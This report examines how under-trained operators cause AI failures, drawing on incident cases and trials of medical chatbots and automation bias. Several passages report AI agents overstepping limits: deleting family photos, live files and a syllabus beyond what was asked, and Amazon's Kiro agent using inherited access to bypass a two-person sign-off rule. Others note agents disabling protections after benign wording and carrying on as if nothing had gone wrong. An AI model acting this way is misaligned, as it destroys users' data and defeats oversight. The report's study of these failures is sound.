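# Operator error in AI systems: how under-trained users cause failures, and how to test for it

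## Operators, their errors and how these differ from attacks

An operator is a person who instructs, supervises or sets up an AI system. Operator error is anything an operator does or fails to do, without malicious intent, that departs from what safe or effective use required. Psychologists and engineers have studied similar errors in aviation, nuclear power and medicine for decades. AI systems widen the problem because they take instructions in ordinary language, often from people with no training in supervising a machine.

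Suppose an office worker keeps two folders of invoices on a shared drive, one for current business and one for superseded drafts. She tells an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or changing files) to "clear out the old invoices", meaning the drafts. The agent instead deletes everything dated before this month from the current-business folder.

The operator gave an instruction that could be read two ways. The agent chose one reading and deleted the invoices without asking. The harm is the loss of the invoices. Its severity depends largely on whether someone kept a backup, which is unrelated to her wording or the agent's interpretation.

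*CONTRA* (2026), a red-teaming study (a structured search for a system's failures) of assistants that users can personalise, reports that agents occasionally took incomplete or ambiguous instructions to extremes without asking what the user meant or confirming their reading. The results included mass deletion of files and messages.

By his own account, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov had an experience similar to the invoice case in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, he asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. The news site dev.ua adds that the agent first asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and that he agreed. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent explained that its script had run a delete command on a folder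 it had wrongly treated as separate and empty. Davidov's permission therefore did not cover deleting the photographs. His request was arguably loose, but Anthropic's guide to tidying a desktop lists rules on what to keep, archive or delete as "optional context", so leaving them out hardly departs from the instructions. Apple's support staff later helped him recover the photographs through iCloud.

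In other cases the instruction was clear and the agent overstepped anyway. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point somewhere else, in this case to the live files. The agent's cleanup followed them and removed 48,218 live files. The developer had also failed to keep a copy elsewhere. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* quotes a now-deleted post in which the developer admitted to not "properly using GitHub", a service that stores code off the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* recounts how William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes to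 an agent he had asked to renumber pages, then recovered them through Dropbox.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports with enough detail to judge recovery, 40% of the harms could not be fully repaired, 29% took substantial effort to undo and 31% were easy to undo. People probably don't often post about a deletion they quickly reversed, so the true share of harms that can't be fully repaired may well be lower.

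### Who the operator is, and what under-training means

Operators include end users who type requests, supervisors who watch the system or approve its actions, and administrators who choose its permissions, settings or training data. On a home computer, one person does all of this, while in a company three different people may do it. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) attributes human error to the people who develop, deploy and use a system. This report doesn't count developers as operators, because their errors are part of making the system.

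An under-trained operator lacks the knowledge or practice needed to use the system safely. The operator may not know enough about the task. For example, someone who doesn't know which invoices the firm must keep cannot tell an agent which ones to leave alone. The operator may also not know the system's limits. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent's working memory lost the user's instruction when the software condensed a long session. An operator who doesn't know that this can happen will assume that a rule given in the morning still applies in the afternoon. Or the operator may not know what to do once something has gone wrong, such as how to stop the agent or where to look for a recoverable copy.

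Older research is only a partial guide to these users. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, point out that the classic work on occasional supervision of machines concerned trained operators of automation with a fixed function. Ordinary users now delegate open-ended tasks in natural language. The paper also concludes from 695 documented incidents that what a person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how someone configured the agent for use, as well as on the underlying model. This limits what training can achieve, because users can't learn to use a stop button that the deployment doesn't have.

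### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Most of the vocabulary for human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. In 1990 he defined an error as any occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance, a definition reproduced in the University of New Mexico's course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he sorts errors by whether the person's actions went as planned and, if they did, whether the plan was adequate.

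- In a slip, the plan is sound and the execution goes wrong, usually because attention was elsewhere. Reason's medical example is a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5. An operator who means to cap an AI purchasing agent at 500 dollars and types 5000 has done the same thing.
- A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse gives a dose late. An operator who intends to suspend an agent's overnight job before maintenance, and forgets, has had a lapse.
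- In a mistake, the actions go as planned but the plan is wrong. An operator might ask for a job to run "without prompts", believing that this only saves some clicking. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) documents computer-use agents (agents that operate a computer as a person would) disabling protections in response to that sort of phrase.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. Zhong and colleagues describe users who tire of constant approval requests and either approve everything blindly or switch on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run unchecked. Where an employer requires staff to review each command, that is a violation.

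Real cases can be hard to classify. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, was using an AI agent to move a website when he realised that a tracking file was missing. He uploaded it, expecting the agent to use it to repair the process, but the agent deleted everything the file tracked. Blaze Media's second-hand account, *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, doesn't make clear whether he had forgotten the file (a lapse) or hadn't known that the agent needed it from the start (a mistake). He admitted relying too heavily on the agent.

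Slips and lapses, mistakes, and violations need different remedies. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, holds that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design can make them rarer and less damaging. It considers training based on good procedures the key to avoiding mistakes. For violations, HSE's *Accident Aetiology* tells investigators to find the motive. This is often a wish to get the job done with badly designed equipment, and the approval fatigue that Zhong and colleagues describe seems to be an example. The HSE also warns that investigators often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations. For example, an employee who turned on automatic approval may not have known there was a rule against it.

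Reason further divides mistakes into knowledge-based and rule-based ones. A knowledge-based mistake happens in a novel situation where the person has no rule to apply, so teaching the missing knowledge should help directly. A rule-based mistake happens when the person misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one. For example, somebody who has used chatbots for two years has learned that a vague request leads at worst to a poor answer, and applies the same rule to an agent that can delete files. Training then has to break the old habit as well as teach a new fact, which is presumably harder.

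Experts still make slips because practice makes a routine automatic, and their conscious attention moves to other things. Reason regards this inattention as necessary for doing the task smoothly, since a person who concentrates on their feet while running down the stairs is more likely to fall. But it also means that an expert may not notice when the routine goes wrong. Experts also tend to supervise several things at once and try out new techniques, which is partly why he holds that the best people can make the worst errors. An administrator on their thousandth permission dialog may therefore be more likely to slip than a nervous beginner on their third, while making far fewer mistakes.

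This evidence comes from aviation, railways and hospitals, and most of it predates AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe for slips, because the claim about slips concerns human attention and not the machine. I am less sure of the claim about mistakes, because AI products change quickly and a rule that is correct for one version may be wrong for the next.

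Reason also objected to explaining accidents by the operator's error alone. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts the "person approach" of blaming individuals for forgetfulness or carelessness with the "system approach" of expecting errors and asking why the defences failed. In the system approach, an accident usually combines active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, with latent conditions that designers and managers created earlier. Reason lists inexperience among the conditions that their decisions produce, so an operator's lack of training partly reflects on whoever gave them the system. British studies of trains passing red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a large proportion of cases, which pointed to poor visibility and siting more than to bad drivers. Similarly, if many users make the same error at the same dialog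 box, its design is worth checking.

### Robustness, error and attack

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its performance and safety when conditions or inputs get worse, whether from fog on a camera, a misworded request or a hacker's forged message. An operator's error differs from an attack in intent and in how the harmful input comes about.

An attacker tries to make the system fail or cause harm, whereas an operator wants it to work. This is true even of most violations, where an operator deliberately breaks a rule. The HSE describes these as usually well-meaning and rarely sabotage.

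Intent is hard to observe from inside a system, so how an input was chosen often matters more to engineers. Attackers try many inputs, keep what works and adapt when a defence appears. Mishra and colleagues give the example of attackers who alter road signs, or put specially designed patches on moving vehicles, to deceive a self-driving car's object detector. Operators' errors arise from ordinary work, and although they fall into recurrent patterns, nobody has selected them for the damage they do. A change that makes a dangerous input ten times rarer in normal use is a real gain against operator error, but it may do very little against an attacker, who will look for that input.

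A case can meet one of the two criteria and not the other. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* describes an attempt to elicit unsafe behaviour with innocent requests. It reports, for instance, that asking for a default to "stick" or to apply to all users could lead an agent to overwrite global configuration files or disable automatic locking. No one in that scenario is hostile, but the researchers were looking for failures. Their result is good evidence that harmless wording can have a harmful outcome, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users will happen to use such wording.

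An honest operator can also let an attacker in. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who approves a seemingly routine command to build a program, but one of the program's components is malicious and silently reads the user's login key. Among their 290 reports, instructions planted by attackers contributed to 21, while the model took a wrong action of its own in 130 (the categories can overlap). Public reports are not a random sample, but these show that an agent can do a lot of damage without an attacker.

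Some official language covers both kinds of cause. A committee of the US National Academies, in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, noted that there was no standard definition of "AI corruption" and supplied one. On its definition, AI corruption is "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of an AI-enabled system's data, hardware or software that has one of three kinds of effect:

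- the system produces missing, inaccurate or misleading results;
- people lose the use of the system, or its usefulness degrades;
- the system exposes hidden information used in training or configuring its AI component.

The committee gives breaking into a server and destroying a sensor as examples of deliberate sources, and heavy rain, fog and faults in hardware or software as examples of accidental ones. None of these is an operator's error, and the definition fits some such errors better than others. An administrator who retrains a model on the wrong files has unintentionally manipulated its data. An ambiguous request might count if requests are treated as data. A supervisor who fails to notice a wrong answer has not manipulated anything, so a test programme built strictly on this definition would miss that failure.

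### Where operator error enters

Operator error enters an AI system through instructions, supervision and set-up. The invoice request was an error of instruction. Supervision covers approving, checking and stepping in, and it is hard because the system may give no sign of trouble. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Set-up covers permissions, settings and any data the operator supplies for training. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which broad access made a seemingly unremarkable request dangerous. Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug, but it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must sign off production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

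One incident can involve more than one of these errors. *CONTRA* found that agents were more likely to carry out harmful actions when triggered by a periodic "heartbeat" signal than when a user addressed them directly, partly because in that mode they tended not to ask the user for confirmation. Choosing that mode is a set-up decision that also removes supervision.

As a working definition, a user-induced failure is one that would not have occurred without an operator error, regardless of who is to blame. Other definitions exist, and applying this one requires specifying which failure is meant. In a case reported by TechRadar, a developer lost 48,218 files after giving a clear instruction to leave them alone. If that account is correct, the deletion was not user-induced, but the permanent loss of the files was user-induced if safe use required keeping a copy on another machine.

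## Incomplete and mistaken instructions

An instruction has to include everything about the task that the AI system can't find out for itself. Information can be lost when the operator decides what to type, when the model interprets it, when the model writes its reply and when the operator reads that reply. The office worker with the invoices knew that the drafts had their own folder but didn't mention it, and the agent guessed wrongly what she meant by "old". If the agent then reported that the old invoices were gone, she would probably have assumed it had done what she wanted.

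An instruction can also be complete but contain a false statement because the operator is mistaken. For example, an operator might wrongly believe that a folder holds only drafts and tell the agent so.

Medicine offers some of the best measurements of these losses, because doctors can agree on the right answer before anyone consults a chatbot.

### A trial of medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), involving 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right service for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.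 Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a service and named the conditions behind their choice. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so those using a chatbot had to judge which facts to give it.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group.

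Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often each model named a relevant condition when working alone and when talking to a participant. It also shows how often each model chose the right service when working alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right service, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
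| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

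On average, the models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario and about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants' final answers included relevant conditions less than 34.5% of the time, so the larger drop came after the model had replied. This is partly understandable, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

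The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and participants in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that names several conditions has an advantage over participants, who named 1.33 on average. The gap in choosing a service is much smaller, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant. The models weren't very good at that task themselves, so participants' poor instructions can explain only part of the failure.

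To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

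The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Some participants coped well with such errors. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic (usually pain from a kidney stone), one participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

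Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing fact may explain the difference, but the symptoms both participants reported were arguably alarming enough to warrant emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat the pair as an example of inconsistency in the model, and a better model might have given both people the right advice.

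Participants had every relevant fact on the screen, whereas a real patient must first notice the symptoms. But a real patient probably tries harder than a volunteer paid £2.25 to play a part. The control group had the same incentives, so the comparison between groups should still hold. The age of the models is a bigger concern, since the data date from August to October 2024.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients chose the right service in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the rates for human participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten runs were either all right or all wrong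 about the service.

The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When they scored ten points higher on choosing a service in one scenario than in another, people scored only two to just over three points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. One likely reason is that GPT-4o keeps its medical knowledge when told to act as though it had none, so it may mention the symptoms that matter.

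Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people would do with a model's help. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### Instructions given in pieces

People often explain a task over several messages, partly because chat products encourage it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this harms models' performance. The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of six tasks, including writing code, querying databases, solving school maths problems and summarising documents. They used a language model to split each instruction into pieces, then checked and edited the results. The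 first piece gives the overall aim, and each later piece adds one detail.

One of the maths problems asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions the melting last. A model that answers just before that will get three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12.

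Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so a tested model that asked about a detail would normally receive it. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models. On average, performance was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. The rewording accounts for little of this loss, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list.

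They divided the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. Aptitude is the model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of each instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score, for example, fell from 82 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24. This makes it hard for operators to learn from experience, because the same way of explaining a task can work well on one attempt and fail on the next.

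The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. They fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier answers when the missing details arrive. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and neglect the ones in between. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output did little to help.

It is debatable whether explaining a task in stages counts as operator error. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused large drops in performance, and giving everything at once was the only effective way to avoid them. Explaining in stages was therefore less effective, but an untrained person would not learn this from an ordinary chat window.

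The simulation doesn't measure real conversations. The researchers acknowledge that splitting instructions into such small pieces is harsh. The test is lenient in other ways, because the simulated user never gets confused or gives up and always supplies every detail in the end. In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues add that a model received credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation, which favours the split condition. They think real losses are probably larger.

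### Newer models

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the tests on GPT-5 and later models, and the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. The article describes the baseline as the bulleted list, not the original instruction, so the two averages may not be strictly comparable.

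In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of task on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 0.137, Grok 4.5's by 0.164 and the older GPT-4o's by 0.193. These are absolute losses, and the researchers scored only the final answer, so the figures aren't comparable with the 39%. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but didn't have the smallest loss, so someone choosing a model by its ordinary test results could pick one that handles split instructions less well.

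Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the failures. They replayed finished conversations with every reply except the last replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes would probably have happened on any rerun, since the models didn't always give the same answer twice, even at the least random setting. The average gain across all tasks was only 0.027, so removing all of a model's earlier replies doesn't help much.

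*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a similar loss on questions that require several facts, and reports that letting the model search for documents improves its answers but doesn't remove the loss. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares conversations in which a user clarifies, rejects or revises a request with single messages containing the same final request. Leading models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow as the conversation went on. An operator who corrects a mistaken instruction therefore can't assume that the model has fully dropped it.

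*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost more points but still scored higher. This design doesn't isolate the effect of conversation as cleanly as Laban's does, because a follow-up question may be harder than the one before it.

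### Typing errors, tone and confident mistakes

A badly typed message can still contain all the necessary information. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), which tests models on patients' untidy accounts, notes that language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier language software did. But even when a model understands a message, the way it is written may still affect the response.

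In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors or uncertain wording. According to MIT News, they concluded that models use such non-clinical information in previously unknown ways. An anxious patient who writes "I think it might sort of hurt" could therefore get different advice from one who writes "it hurts", even though both need the same care.

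Tone can also influence doctors, so a fair test needs a human comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) asked both clinicians and models whether a patient could manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician, and whether further resources were needed. When only the patient's gender or the style of the writing changed, the models altered their recommendations more than the clinicians did. It is unclear how far the newest models share this weakness. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models with physicians on the same three questions, still includes GPT-4o, an older model, among those it tests.

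Confident wording can cause errors when the operator is wrong. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tested how models respond when a question omits part of a patient's record or includes someone else's opinion. GPT-4o's accuracy was fairly stable whichever type of information was missing, but it dropped when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively. Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when the patient's data was incomplete. The paper advises users to hedge their language and supply the full history, examination findings and test results. Most people don't have all of that information, and someone convinced that they have a migraine is unlikely to hedge.

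### Stronger models and clarifying questions

Better models could plausibly eliminate some of these errors. A stronger model can work out what a misspelt word means and make better guesses about what people usually want. An agent can also look for what the operator left out. The invoice agent could have searched the shared drive, found a folder of superseded drafts and worked out which files the office worker meant.

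But there are some facts that only the operator knows. Suppose ten people send a chatbot exactly the same message about a headache. One of them has a dangerous bleed, which she could have signalled by saying that the pain began suddenly. Advising all ten to rest would endanger her, while advising all ten to call an ambulance would send the other nine to hospital needlessly. Greater medical knowledge can help the model decide which error is worse, but the model can't tell the ten people apart without asking them something.

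Doctors deal with this by interviewing the patient. Bean and colleagues point out that patients may not know which symptoms are important, and that a chatbot for patients will need similar interviewing skills. Operators can answer a question such as "Did the pain start suddenly?" without knowing that the answer matters, so such questions are especially useful to people without training.

Current evidence suggests that models don't reliably ask for missing details. In Laban's simulations, the details were available on request, but models tended to attempt an answer first. Warning them in advance that the user would probably reveal the task gradually and leave things out improved performance by only 1%. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß studied conversations about maths questions, some of which had no solution. They looked at whether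 models raised problems themselves and how they reacted when the user did. Models differed greatly, from almost completely resisting appropriate corrections to being easily manipulated. A model that accepts any correction is a poor safeguard against a mistaken operator, even if it asks many questions.

Asking for clarification also has drawbacks. An agent that asks about every detail will annoy its users, and people who approve requests carelessly because they get so many may well answer these questions carelessly too. The operator may not know the answer. Any answer also arrives in a later message, and models often handle information badly when it is spread over several messages.

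Restating the whole task helps with that last difficulty. On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when the instructions were split across messages. Its score rose to 76.6 when Laban and colleagues added a final message repeating every detail, but only to 65.3 when each new message repeated all the earlier details. In both cases, the conversation still contained the model's earlier wrong answers, which may be why neither method closed the gap.

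Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result, so that the earlier wrong answers are not included. This method can't supply a fact the user never mentioned, and it only helps people who realise the conversation has gone wrong.

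## Failing to notice when the AI is wrong

Even a complete and accurate instruction can lead to a wrong result, so someone usually has to check an AI system's output or watch what it does. To stop an error, the operator must notice it, understand it and intervene in time, and the intervention must work.

Suppose the office worker is at her desk while the agent deletes invoices from the wrong folder. If she doesn't know that an agent's progress reports can be wrong, she may trust them and never open the folder. If she sees the folder shrinking, she may think the agent is moving the files to an archive. If she realises that it is deleting them, she still has to know how to stop it, and an agent can delete thousands of files while she searches the menus. Even if she stops it, the invoices it has already deleted are lost unless she knows how to restore them.

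### Over-reliance and disuse

An operator can go wrong by accepting bad output or by rejecting good output. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people use automation, called these errors "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. Their "misuse" involves no bad intent, so "over-reliance" is a clearer name for it. Signing an AI-written contract without reading it is over-reliance if the contract needed checking. Throwing away a correct AI translation and paying for a new one, out of general distrust, is disuse.

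In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without a language model alongside their usual resources. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Disuse may explain why having the model didn't help the doctors more.

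The doctors who had the model therefore missed most of the benefit it could have given them. They may have rejected good suggestions, or they may have described the cases to it badly, as members of the public did in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The rate of uncaught errors

The number of errors that get through depends on both the AI and the person checking it. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, and d the share of those errors that the operator catches and corrects. Then:

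uncaught error rate = e(1 − d)

The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from any real system.

| Situation | AI's error rate (e) | Share caught (d) | Uncaught error rate | Uncaught errors in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 40 |
| Inattentive operator | 2% | 40% | 1.2% | 120 |
| Better AI, operator who has relaxed | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 50 |

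With the same AI, the inattentive operator lets through three times as many errors as the attentive one. In the last row, the AI makes half as many errors, but if the attentive operator relaxes and d falls from 80% to 50%, the uncaught rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. The better AI reduces uncaught errors only if the operator still catches more than 60% of them.

There are two reasons to expect d to fall as an AI improves. In *Patriot Wars*, an account of the US Army's Patriot missile system, Hawley (2017) reports that long periods of successful operation make operators complacent, so they skip checks they should make. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since the developers will probably have fixed the obvious ones first. Neither reason means that d will fall enough to cancel the improvement.

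In practice, d is the probability that an operator succeeds at all four steps: noticing the error, understanding it, intervening in time and making the intervention work. If the operator has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, d is only about 66%.

The formula also leaves out disuse. Suppose the attentive operator in the first row catches 160 of the 200 errors but also rejects 10% of the 9,800 correct outputs. She will reject 1,140 outputs, 86% of them correct. People in that position may well stop checking.

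### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can estimate d by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what a mammogram shows. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

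| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a rough measure of d. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about one wrong suggestion in five, and even the very experienced corrected fewer than half. The middle column shows some disuse, because a radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a correct suggestion did not follow good advice. Very experienced radiologists did this nearly as often as inexperienced ones, so experience helped mainly against over-reliance.

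These radiologists differed in their experience of radiology, not of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that a team led by Ihsan Qazi ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

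Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

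These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the cases with planted errors. The comparison group received good AI advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap may be a benefit that the other group missed rather than harm from being misled.

Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. But every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, or by how much.

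Over-reliance doesn't appear in every study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which the researchers checked whether doctors were adopting the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. They did hardly better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

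The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't measure d, because the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored PreA or if PreA had suggested what they would have written anyway.

### Warnings, explanations and lessons

A warning can draw the operator's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated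 the rating by averaging across three language models from different families.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the group without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial.

The effect could also be smaller outside the trial, because the errors were planted. Three other models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they are probably worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes, since models with similar training data may make the same ones. If they miss a mistake, the green light beside the wrong answer might make the doctor trust it more.

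It's less clear whether explanations would help. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than a model's output deserves, but says the studies it identified had not tested this directly. If the concern is justified, asking a model to explain a wrong answer could make the answer more convincing.

Studies of teaching have so far produced weaker evidence. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and the rest didn't change. Students who did badly at first improved the most.

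Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than those who did not change. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. The study compared each student before and after using AI, so it doesn't show what the lecture contributed.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI. But the larger average benefit could come entirely from doctors making better use of good advice, even if they catch no more of the bad advice than before.

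### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Its software predates language models, but its crews had much the same job as someone who oversees an AI agent. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

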